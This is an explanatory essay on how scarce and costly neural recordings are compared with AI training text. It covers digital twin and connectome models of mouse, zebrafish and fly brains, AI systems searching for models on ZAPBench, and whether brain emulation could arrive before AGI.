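One of the largest collections of single-neuron recordings holds about 150 billion measurements from mouse cortex. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. This hundredfold difference understates how scarce neural data are, because a single measurement of a neuron probably gives a modeller much less information than a word of text does, and new measurements cost far more to collect.

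### Electrodes, calcium and voltage

Electrodes pick up the voltage changes around nearby neurons. The most widely used probe, Neuropixels, is a thin needle with hundreds or thousands of recording sites. It times spikes to the millisecond, but records only the hundreds to a few thousand neurons along its path. More needles would reach more neurons but damage more tissue. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the longest single session with temporarily inserted probes at about three to four hours.

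Calcium imaging records far more neurons, but more slowly. *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (Demas, Manley et al., 2021) reports recordings of about a million neurons in mouse cortex. The microscope measured each neuron only about twice a second, which is too slow to separate one spike from the next.

They also reached only half a millimetre below the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. By their formula, a laser needs about 12 times as much power to get the same signal from that depth as from the surface, and about 150 times as much from one millimetre. The volume they imaged was about 3% of a mouse brain.

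Voltage imaging uses a protein whose brightness changes with a neuron's voltage, so it can show single spikes in many neurons at once. *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy* (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026) calls it the only viable way to do this in animals as small as larval zebrafish, where inserting many electrodes is not feasible. *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reports measuring, about 200 times a second, up to 19,039 neurons, which is roughly a quarter of the neurons in the fish's brain.

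Most of these recordings lasted 35 seconds. The voltage sensor's signal is weak, so the microscope used about 33 times as much light as calcium imaging, and this light halved the sensor's brightness in three and a half minutes. The researchers paralysed the fish to keep them still. Moving blood cells cast flickering shadows that looked like spikes, so the team discarded between 8% and 41% of the cells in each fish. The sensor also responds so briefly that about 30% of spikes fell between measurements.

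A neural network helped by outlining the neurons, but in one fish people still had to add about 80 that it had missed in each of 30 layers. In simulations, a slower sensor lost almost no spikes at the same sampling rate, but no sensor yet is both slow enough and bright enough. AI might help design one, but researchers would still have to test it in living fish, as Wang and colleagues did with five existing sensors.

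None of the three methods shows much of the brain's chemistry. The worm *C. elegans* has more than 300 neuropeptides, molecules that neurons release to influence one another. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of such signals in any animal.

### How far the data rates fall short

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that calcium imaging has covered about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain, but too slowly to show most spikes.

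Even in the worm, the best recordings cover only about half of its 300 or so neurons, for a few minutes at a time. A crawling worm's head moves nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into loops, so software loses track of which neuron is which. One of the main datasets covers about 150 neurons in each of roughly 60 worms, with about 1,000 minutes of recording in total, made in 16-minute sessions.

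A recording's data rate is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of measurements per second. The last two rows of the table show what a complete recording would need at 200 measurements per second, the figure Schons uses.

| Recording | Neurons | Measurements per neuron per second | Values per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium | 150 | 1.7 | 255 |
| Mouse cortex, calcium | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
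| Larval zebrafish, voltage | 19,000 | 200 | 3.8 million |
| Whole mouse brain (needed) | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain (needed) | 86 billion | 200 | 17 trillion |

The zebrafish recording has the highest rate of the three, even though it covers about a fiftieth as many neurons as the mouse recording.

Schons says today's imaging measures a million neurons 20 times a second and gives the rate as 10^6, perhaps as shorthand for "millions". The product is 2 × 10^7, or 20 million values a second. Recording a whole mouse brain would require 700 times that rate, and a human brain 860,000 times. But Demas and colleagues measured their million neurons only twice a second, so compared with their rate the gap is about 7,000-fold for the mouse and nearly nine-million-fold for the human.

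Even 200 measurements a second may not be enough, since Wang and colleagues missed almost a third of spikes at that rate. Slower sensors would reduce the misses but wouldn't increase the number of neurons recorded.

### Tokens and spikes

The 150 billion measurements come from *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), which combined recordings of 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. The microscopes measured each neuron 6 to 14 times a second, so the recordings cover roughly one to three hours per neuron, and 400 to 1,000 hours over all 323 sessions. In April the team promised to release the full dataset within six months. The MICrONS recordings, which are already public, cover about 75,000 neurons in one mouse over about 19 hours.

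AI companies rarely disclose how much text they use to train their best models, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. That is about 240 times the number of neural measurements Willeke and colleagues had.

Such ratios mean little, because the number of measurements depends on the equipment. A neuron that fires once a second produces 3,600 spikes in an hour. A microscope that measures it ten times a second records 36,000 values, and an electrode sampled 1,000 times a second records 3.6 million, though the neuron's activity is the same. At 1,000 samples a second, a recording of every neuron in a human brain would produce more values in one second than Llama 3 had training tokens, but nobody would expect to learn as much from that second as from trillions of words.

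Researchers don't agree on what counts as a token in neural data. Willeke and colleagues count each measurement of each neuron as a token. In *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026), a token is one spike, labelled with its neuron and exact time. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) divides the recording into small patches of space and time, and with the smallest patches, 97% of the tokens were blank. *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* (2026) compares one moment of neural activity to a letter, which carries little meaning by itself.

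Neural measurements can be converted very roughly into text tokens by comparing the size of model that each can support. Willeke and colleagues gained little from models with more than 80 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and concluded that they were short of data. A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens per parameter, so a language model of that size would need about 1.6 billion tokens. By this measure, their 150 billion measurements were equivalent to about one token per hundred measurements. The calculation leaves out the extra parameters that describe each individual neuron, and predicting cortex may be a different kind of problem from predicting text. But it suggests that the true shortage is much worse than a hundredfold.

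### What one more recording adds

Costs are easier to compare than token counts. An AI company can copy another page of existing text for almost nothing. According to Schons, a project to record from larval zebrafish and then map the same brains has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its main result so far is a recording of 70,000 neurons in one fish. Later fish should be much cheaper, because much of that money was spent on developing the methods.

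Recordings also cover few situations. The mice in Willeke and colleagues' dataset ran on a wheel with their heads fixed while they watched films, photographs and moving patterns. A model trained on these recordings has no examples of what the same neurons do when a mouse looks for food, fights, raises young or learns a task. Text, by contrast, covers almost everything people have thought worth writing down. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in every species, recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life.

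Many of the measurements are also partly redundant. *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics* (Manley, Demas et al., 2024) found that sixteen patterns, all related to the mouse's behaviour, accounted for half of the variation in the activity of a million neurons. A neuron that mostly follows those patterns adds little to a dataset that already contains thousands like it.

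The other half of the variation is harder to dismiss. The more neurons Manley and colleagues included, the more distinct patterns they found, with no sign of a limit. In electrode recordings, *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* found that the number of patterns grows more slowly than the number of neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore seems to increase the number of patterns, but not to double it. The rarer patterns have no obvious link to behaviour and may reflect internal processes such as thought, so an emulation could not safely leave them out.

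Recordings from different animals don't share a vocabulary the way books do. The word "mouse" is the same token in every book, but each recording session captures a different set of neurons, and no neuron in one mouse corresponds exactly to a neuron in another. The closest exception is the worm, in which researchers can identify the same 300 or so neurons in every animal. But even between worms of the same age and sex, up to 40–50% of the synaptic connections can differ.

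### Watching and perturbing

More recordings of the same kind may not be enough to determine how a brain works. Suppose neuron B usually fires just after neuron A. A may be driving B, or an unrecorded third neuron may be driving both, with its signal reaching A first. Models based on either explanation could predict the recordings equally well, no matter how long they are. Researchers can test the first explanation by silencing A. If B keeps firing as before, they can rule it out.

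This ambiguity matters more for an emulation than for a simulation, because an emulation has to get the causes right. For example, the model of spikes on electrode arrays was trained only on spontaneous activity, from lab-grown clumps of human brain cells and slices of brain from two surgical patients. It can therefore generate the activity that such tissue produces when left alone, but it can't predict how the tissue would respond to stimulation.

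Optogenetics lets researchers test causes directly by adding light-sensitive proteins to neurons, then switching chosen neurons on or off with light while recording the others. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 study of the worm that used this method to measure how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all possible pairs, counting each direction separately. The signals often did not follow the routes that the worm's connectome predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. A wiring diagram or a passive recording would not have revealed this mismatch.

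Testing every neuron is realistic only in small animals. If each test took ten seconds, stimulating every neuron once would take 50 minutes in the worm and 22 years in a mouse, and researchers still couldn't record how most of the mouse's other neurons responded. They could save time by stimulating several neurons at once, or by using the connectome to choose the most informative tests. In 2023 researchers proposed working out the inputs and outputs of every worm neuron in this way, and expected even that to take thousands of hours of experiments.

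AI developers can get data and run experiments much more easily than neuroscientists can. People had already written the text they use for other reasons, and developers can generate new practice problems that a computer can check. They can also switch any part of an artificial network on or off and see exactly what changes. Neuroscientists can use a model to generate artificial recordings just as easily, but they need a real brain to check whether those recordings are right.

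AI could still make each hour of recording from an animal more useful. In a closed-loop experiment, a model analyses the neurons' responses as they arrive and chooses the next image to show or the next neuron to stimulate. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that this could greatly reduce the recording needed to predict how a neuron responds. This approach works best when researchers already have a reasonable model of the brain area, so it may help most in heavily studied areas such as the visual cortex.

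### How fast recording capacity is growing

The shortage would matter less if recording improved quickly enough. According to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), the number of neurons that electrodes could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) confirmed that the trend had continued and that calcium imaging was improving faster. The latest estimates, in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, are that the number doubles every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging. If those trends continue, by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons would be common and imaging would reach 10 million neurons.

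At 1.6 years per doubling, going from a million neurons to all 70 million in a mouse brain would take only about ten years. But as *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out, "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. Demas and colleagues recorded 200,000 neurons about five times a second and a million neurons about twice a second, so recording five times as many neurons only doubled the data rate.

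In imaging, data rates have grown more slowly than the number of neurons recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that data rates rose about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling every 2.6 years. If that continued, closing the 7,000-fold gap for the mouse would take about 33 years. By comparison, AI companies' computing power doubles in less than eight months.

Most of this growth came before AI tools could have done much to help, so AI might speed it up. But growth might also slow, because researchers have so far mainly recorded the neurons that are easiest to reach. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical limits, such as how far light travels through tissue. Better software can recover a weak signal from a noisy image only if some of that signal reached the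 microscope.

### Making do with less

Training a model on recordings from several animals reduces the amount of recording needed from each one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes a model trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse, it predicted the responses of that mouse's neurons as well as a model trained on 76 minutes from the new mouse alone. The shared part of the model had already learned how mouse visual cortex usually responds, so the new recording was needed only to adapt the model to this mouse's neurons.

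Pooling recordings from many animals might provide enough data for the worm. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity about 20 steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. The researchers estimated from how the errors shrank with more data that predicting 180 steps ahead would take about 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes per worm, that is about 2,200 hours of recording, or about nine months for one microscope running eight hours a day. Automated worm handling would make this easier, and several laboratories could share the work.

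It is less clear how far recordings from larger animals can be pooled. *BrainWideBench* (2026) is a common test of how well models transfer from one animal to another across many brain regions. *Neural Data Needs Semantic Tokenization* proposes tokens that describe the joint activity of all the recorded neurons between two events in the animal's behaviour, so a model doesn't need to identify individual neurons. This makes recordings easier to combine, but an emulation eventually has to assign the activity to particular neurons.

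The most ambitious response to the shortage of neural recordings is to record less and infer the rest of the brain's activity from its structure. Researchers can record from only part of a living brain, and only briefly, but they can map a dead one for as long as they like. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using the detailed data from worms, flies and fish to train models that predict a neuron's behaviour from its connections and molecules, then applying what researchers learn to the mouse.

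Training such a model is a machine learning problem, so AI tools should speed it up considerably. But the training requires examples in which researchers have both recorded and mapped the same neurons, and these are extremely rare. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data it would need. The worm results are a reason for caution, because even a complete wiring diagram of 300 neurons often failed to predict where signals went.

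## Models of cortex trained on recordings

A digital twin is a neural network trained on recordings from a brain area to predict how its neurons respond to new inputs. Researchers can use one to predict how the MICrONS mouse's neurons would have responded to a video it never saw, even though the mouse died in March 2018. Building a twin doesn't require measuring synapses, because it learns from the recordings how the neurons' activity depends on what the animal sees and does. Once the recordings exist, the rest is machine learning, so AI tools should help a lot. It is less clear how much a good twin helps researchers build an emulation.

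### One core for many mice

To build the twin, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) first recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 other mice. Its network has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position. The second processes the mouse's running and pupil size, which indicate how alert it was. The third, the core, combines the video with these signals and extracts visual features. The fourth, the readout, predicts each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of 512 features at the spot in the image to which that neuron responds.

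The team trained the core on eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos. For each new mouse they trained only the other three parts, which is why the model needs so little recording from a new animal. Models trained on recordings from many animals and then adapted to new animals or tasks are called neural foundation models.

They scored the model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the neurons' responses, so a perfect model would score 1. In tests on four new mice, the foundation model scored above 0.65 on natural videos after less than 30 minutes of recording from each. Squaring the score gives roughly the share of the predictable variation that a model explains, which is about 42% for a score of 0.65.

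Earlier models trained on natural videos did poorly on artificial patterns. This model was also trained only on natural videos, but it predicted responses to still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, moving dots and patterned noise. With 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on the drifting stripes.

The shared core was especially useful for the MICrONS mouse, because each of its 14 recordings provided only 33 to 53 minutes of training data. Depending on the recording, the typical neuron's score was between 0.48 and 0.65 without the core and between 0.58 and 0.76 with it. Even in the highest-scoring recording, the model left more than 40% of the typical neuron's predictable variation unexplained.

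A twin this accurate can replace some experiments, which frees the mouse's limited recording time for others. For example, neuroscientists often measure which angle of line or edge a neuron prefers. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the angle measured in the twin typically differed from the one measured in the mouse by only 4 degrees.

Models can also help design experiments. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* recorded responses to 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict them, and used the network to create new images for particular neurons. It then showed those images to the same neurons in the living mouse. The network could search through far more possible images than anyone could test at the microscope, but checking the results still required the mouse.

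### From activity to anatomy

A neuron's 512 weights describe which visual features it responds to. Wang, Fahey and colleagues call these weights its functional barcode, a term unrelated to the protein barcodes used in brain mapping. They tested whether the weights also contained anatomical information, which the model had never received.

A simple classifier given a neuron's barcode identified which of four visual areas the neuron was in 68% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It identified the neuron's cell type, out of 11, 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Some of the cell-type accuracy could have come from image quality, because image quality falls with depth and different cell types lie at different depths. But the barcodes still improved the predictions when the classifier was also given each neuron's depth.

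Other MICrONS studies found that the barcodes helped predict the shape of neurons' branches and, even after accounting for how close their fibres were, which neurons connect. The study of model-designed images also used the foundation model to compare connected neurons, and found that neurons receiving a signal tolerated more variation in an image than the neurons sending it. Researchers could not have found this pattern from the wiring map or the recordings alone.

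These results suggest that recordings could one day fill gaps in a wiring map. They can't yet replace one, because a classifier that misidentifies two thirds of cell types would be a poor basis for an emulation.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

The mouse models cover a small part of the brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) sets the harder task of forecasting the activity of nearly a whole brain. It uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old zebrafish, with each neuron measured every 0.9 seconds for about two hours. The fish's head was fixed but its tail was free. It saw nine kinds of visual scene, including flashes, darkness, and moving stripes that it tried to swim along with.

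A model receives either the last 4 or the last 256 measurements of each neuron and predicts the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and recorded values. Developers can use 70% of the data from eight of the scenes for training and 10% for choosing between models. The remaining 20% is for testing, along with all the data from the ninth scene. The test was inspired by a shared test for weather forecasting that had helped machine learning researchers make rapid progress.

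The first results were modest. Most models beat a forecast that averaged each neuron's recent activity. But when models had only 4 past measurements and had to forecast half a minute ahead, more than half of the 120 training runs did worse than a baseline that repeated each neuron's average response to the same scene.

Given 256 past measurements, a model that forecast each neuron from its own past did about as well as models that could combine information from many neurons. Presumably those models made little use of how neurons influence one another, which an emulation has to reproduce. Nobody knows how accurate a forecast could get, because some of the fish's activity is random and some depends on smells, touch and sounds that the researchers didn't control.

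### An AI system enters the contest

ZAPBench is the kind of problem AI tools handle best, because a computer can score every attempt. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system called ERA on it in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it and records the score. A search algorithm then picks an earlier program for the language model to rewrite, favouring those with high scores but sometimes returning to ones it has rarely picked. People can also give ERA ideas from published papers. Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

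ERA beat the human-made baselines, but only slightly. When predicting one step ahead from 4 past measurements, the best human-designed model had an error of 0.0182. Bicker (2026), in *Aster*, reports an error of 0.0176 for ERA, about 3% lower. ERA used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model from 2025, so the same search with a current model might do better.

The saving in time and computing was larger. Aygün and colleagues report that ERA cuts the exploration of a set of ideas from weeks or months to hours or days. Going from a month to a day would be a task speed-up of about 30. Bicker's company used its own AI agent, Aster, to match the human-designed model in two and a half days. Aster made 34 attempts, each limited to three hours or less on one older chip. The whole search used at most 62 hours of chip time, while training the human-designed model once took 576 hours on much faster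 chips.

AI therefore already speeds up the modelling step, by a factor that seems closer to the speedup in machine learning than to that in the rest of neuroscience. It is less certain how much better the models have become, because a 3% reduction in error is small if the lowest possible error is 0.005 and large if it is 0.017, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the true one.

Scores from different recordings can't be usefully compared. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports errors below 0.02, but its model predicts the probability of spikes in fish other than the one used for ZAPBench. All the ZAPBench scores come from a two-hour recording of that one fish, and better software can't supply data from another.

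### More recordings or larger models

AI systems that design better models of the brain could bring rapid progress if current models are too small or too crude, but they will bring much less if the limit is recordings. To test which is the limit, Willeke and colleagues trained versions of OmniMouse in different sizes on different numbers of recording sessions.

The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, where 1 is perfect. These figures are lower than those for the MICrONS foundation model partly because they are not corrected for noise.

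| Model size (parameters) | Recording sessions | Next second of activity, from past activity | Next second, from past activity and the video | Mouse's behaviour, from neural activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 5 million | 323 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 80 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 300 million | 323 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

The largest model did no better than the one with 80 million parameters. Adding more recordings kept improving the models, and it helped large models more than small ones. Language models, by contrast, have mostly advanced through increases in model size, because companies had enough text to keep gaining from larger models.

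Adding data also improves the models slowly. For the smallest model in the table, a fortyfold increase in sessions raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.32 when the video was included as input. If each further doubling of sessions added the same amount, another 0.07 would take about 13,000 sessions. A larger model or more varied recordings might reduce that number. Willeke and colleagues suspect that their videos were too similar.

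Results from other studies are more mixed. POYO+, a 2025 model trained on about 100,000 neurons, infers what an animal is doing or seeing from its neural activity, but its developers didn't test scale extensively. Willeke and colleagues also cite a zebrafish study in which longer recordings improved forecasts, and a study of monkeys and people in which differences between recordings limited the benefit of adding more. By contrast, a study of brain scans from people listening to language found no sign that larger models stop helping. How much scale helps may depend on the brain area and on what the instrument measures.

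Willeke and colleagues hope that larger and richer datasets will give models of cortex sudden new abilities, as they did for language models. That is possible, but so far it rests only on the analogy. For single neurons in mouse cortex, the evidence suggests that recordings are the bottleneck. If so, an AI system that tries a thousand network designs overnight would soon run out of improvements to find, and researchers would have to collect more recordings.

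### Flies built from wiring

A model built from a connectome starts at the other end. It needs a wiring map but hardly any recordings. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published one that covers the whole brain of a fruit fly, based on the FlyWire map. Each neuron follows a simple rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. If V is a neuron's voltage, then at each time step

new V = k × V + the sum of w × s over all the neurons that connect to it

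Here k is slightly below 1, so the voltage gradually leaks away. For each connected neuron, s is 1 if it has just fired and 0 otherwise. The weight w is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and is positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. When the voltage V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. Software had predicted from the data which neurons excite and which inhibit, so AI contributed to this model as well as to the map.

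Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, say such models have predicted how neurons respond and which circuits matter in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 Eon Systems, the San Francisco company where Shiu works, connected the model to a simulated body. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Eon reported 91% accuracy in behaviour without training the model on how flies behave.

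That figure covers only a handful of behaviours. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not follow each signal from the brain to the muscle it controls. The team had to infer which movement the brain's activity stood for and then make the simulated body perform it. As with the fly in Minecraft, some of the realistic behaviour may come from that translation. Nexithon Technologies argues that most of it came from the wiring, but tests with scrambled wiring have had mixed results.

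The model's biggest omission is learning. Its weights never change, so the simulated fly can't learn to avoid something that harmed it or remember where it found food. A more detailed map would not solve this, because it would show the synapses at one moment and not the rules by which they change. The model also leaves out the branching shape of each neuron and the behaviour of the receptors at its synapses.

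The lack of a connectome is a bigger obstacle to doing the same for larger brains, such as the mouse's, than computing power is. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain made of fairly simple model neurons would need about 10^14 operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single leading chip is fast enough, and four to seven would have enough memory, although moving signals between them could slow the model down.

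### A debate and a plan for the human brain

Several teams are now spending tens of millions of dollars on the idea that brain models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) lists Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink among those that released or began building such models this year. In November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body.

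The MICrONS foundation model offers some support for the idea that researchers can learn about the brain by studying a model of it. The model helped researchers find a relationship between what neurons respond to and how they connect, even though its inner workings are hard to interpret. But a model can also predict neural activity well while working differently from the brain, and then studying how it works would not teach researchers how the brain does.

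The mouse recordings don't capture how an animal's movements change what it sees, because the mice watched videos that did not depend on what they did. The zebrafish experiment included some of this feedback, since the speed of the stripes depended on how hard the fish tried to swim. A body may not matter much for understanding how an image becomes activity in visual cortex, but it is hard to see how an emulation could behave like an animal without one.

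Stanford's project is the most ambitious of these efforts. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university plans to scan about 100 people for a total of 14,000 hours over five years, then train a foundation model on the data. Venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. According to the article, it is still unclear whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful.

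The plan works out to 140 hours of scanning per person, or about 54 hours a week across all participants for five years. AI can't shorten the time people spend in the scanners. The project would collect at least 14 times as many hours of data as OmniMouse had, but the measurements are far coarser. It will use functional MRI and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of large groups of neurons from outside the head. A model trained on these data might predict how a person's brain responds to a film or a drug, but it couldn't represent that person's individual neurons, because the scanners don't measure them.

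### Is a twin an emulation?

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires an emulation to produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. Four tests help show whether a model meets this requirement. The model should predict responses to situations unlike its training data, respond correctly when someone disturbs its neurons, learn as the animal would, and keep behaving realistically for a long time.

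The MICrONS foundation model generalizes fairly well, at least to new patterns on a screen. But accurate prediction is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated zebrafish whose connections were all known. A language model searched for programs that predicted the activity of 36 units in the fish's circuit for motion detection and swimming. The best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods.

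The program's accuracy fell sharply when the simulated fish saw a combination of movements that was missing from the training data. The program also had the wrong circuit. Its units in one layer drove one another, whereas in the simulated fish that layer took its signals from the layer before. The program relied on a shortcut that worked only for familiar scenes, but it would have come first if models were ranked by their error on familiar data, as they are in many benchmarks.

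When the researchers ran the true circuit without the signals from the fish's eyes, its activity died away, so it predicted worse than a simple average of recent activity. A benchmark that leaves out part of what an animal senses may therefore score a wrong model above the right one.

Disturbing the neurons is a more direct test of causes, but the MICrONS foundation model can't be tested this way. It computes each neuron's activity from the video, the eye position and the mouse's behaviour, so the neurons in the model have no effect on one another. Silencing one of them would leave the rest unchanged, whereas in a real cortex the neurons it excites or inhibits would respond differently.

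OmniMouse can predict some neurons' activity from that of others, but it learned only from passive recordings, which can't show how neurons affect each other. Models with realistic biology seem to capture these effects better. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski cite a 2025 study in which such models predicted the effects of switching neurons on and off with light more reliably than generic networks did.

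Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, and no current model comes close to passing. The weights of the digital twins and the fly models are fixed after training. Most recordings last minutes or hours, so they contain few examples of slow learning from which a model could infer the rules.

Long-term behaviour is almost untested. OmniMouse predicts one second ahead, and ZAPBench tests predictions up to half a minute ahead. Beyond that, a model has to build on its own predictions, and its errors can accumulate. Its activity should keep realistic rhythms and variety, but it needn't match the animal's spike for spike, since even two runs of the same brain would diverge. ZAPBench suggests measuring such properties, because average error can't detect when they are missing. The fly models can in principle run indefinitely, but they have no memory,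 so a year of simulation will leave the fly unchanged.

A digital twin is therefore a simulation, and often a very good one. The fly models are less accurate in many ways and still fall far short of emulation, but they are closer to it in kind because each part corresponds to a real neuron and can affect the others.

The simulated zebrafish also suggests a way to combine the two approaches. In a second search, the researchers gave the language model a list of which connections existed, but not their strengths or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from that search handled the unfamiliar movements much better. It inferred the pattern of excitation and inhibition, and its error in connection strengths was more than 30 times smaller. It also followed the true circuit much more closely when the researchers pushed all its units to their maximum and let them recover.

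If the same is true of real brains, a plain wiring map and recordings from the same animal might be enough to infer much of what electron microscopes can't show. That would make emulation considerably cheaper. But the simulated circuit had only 36 units, almost no noise and no hidden inputs, unlike the brain of a real fish.

The ZAPBench fish could provide the first proper test in a vertebrate, because researchers have also imaged its whole brain in enough detail to see the synapses. Once they finish mapping the brain, an AI system could take only days to search for models that fit both the map and the recordings. Collecting the data has taken years, since the project appears to be the one that Schons dates to 2019.

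## What the difference in speed means for building emulations first

AI tools could make neuroscience several times faster and still make the emulation-first strategy less likely to work, because the strategy requires a human brain emulation to exist before AGI does. Its chances depend on how much work each field has left and on whether the tools speed up neuroscience more than they speed up AI research.

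### The arrival condition

Let W_E be the years of work left before the first human brain emulation if researchers had no AI tools, and W_A the same for AGI. Let s_E and s_A be the average field speed-ups over the time that remains. Emulation comes first only if

W_E / s_E < W_A / s_A

Suppose that emulation needs 20 more years of unaided work and AGI needs 10. If AI tools double the pace of AI research, AGI arrives in five years, and neuroscience has to move four times as fast for emulation to arrive at the same time. With METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speed-up for AI developers as a whole, AGI would take about seven years, and neuroscience would need a 2.8-fold speed-up.

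| Speed-up in AI research | Speed-up in neuroscience | Years until AGI | Years until emulation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 5 | 16.7 | 11.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, then 4, then 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |

Speeding up both fields equally doesn't change whether AGI or emulation arrives first, but doubling the pace of both halves the gap from ten years to five. Governments would then need to delay AGI by less time for emulation to come first. If neuroscience speeds up by a factor of only 1.2 while machine learning still doubles its pace, emulation arrives sooner than it would have without AI, but further behind AGI.

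In the last row, AI research keeps speeding up because each model helps build the next. AI researchers do two years' worth of work in the first year, four in the second, and the remaining four in the first half of the third. To finish at the same time, neuroscience would have to average eight times its old pace over those two and a half years.

Unequal speed-ups can also reverse the order in which emulation and AGI arrive. If emulation needed 10 years of unaided work and AGI needed 20, emulation would come first without AI tools. But if the tools made AI research 3 times as fast and neuroscience only 1.2 times as fast, AGI would arrive in 6.7 years and emulation in 8.3.

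A fourfold speed-up is a lot to expect in neuroscience, where so much of the time goes on work with animals, tissue and microscopes. It would cut the 20 years to five, so by Amdahl's law it would be impossible if the steps that AI can't shorten took more than five years.

### When people expect each to arrive

Nobody knows W_E or W_A. Forecasters publish dates instead, and these usually already account for the help they expect from AI. Dividing the time until such a date by a speed-up would count that help twice.

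Schons thinks researchers could build an accurate, well-tested emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. Schons bases this estimate on dozens of conversations with experts, trends in the technology and guesswork. If this first step succeeds, Schons's optimistic dates for larger brains are the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human. Those dates already account for help from AI. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

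*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo that relies partly on an AI model's rough calculations, broadly accepts these dates. But it suggests that Schons means an emulation with fixed synapses, which couldn't learn. That reading is questionable, since Schons lists changing connections as essential. The distinction still matters, because an emulation that behaves realistically for a few seconds would probably arrive well before one that could work on a problem for months.

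Forecasts for AGI range from next year to the middle of the century. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Lee compares this with LEAP, a forecasting panel that defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what people cost. The panel's median forecast this spring was 2050.

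In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. It is narrower than AGI but would probably lead to AGI soon afterwards. Before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

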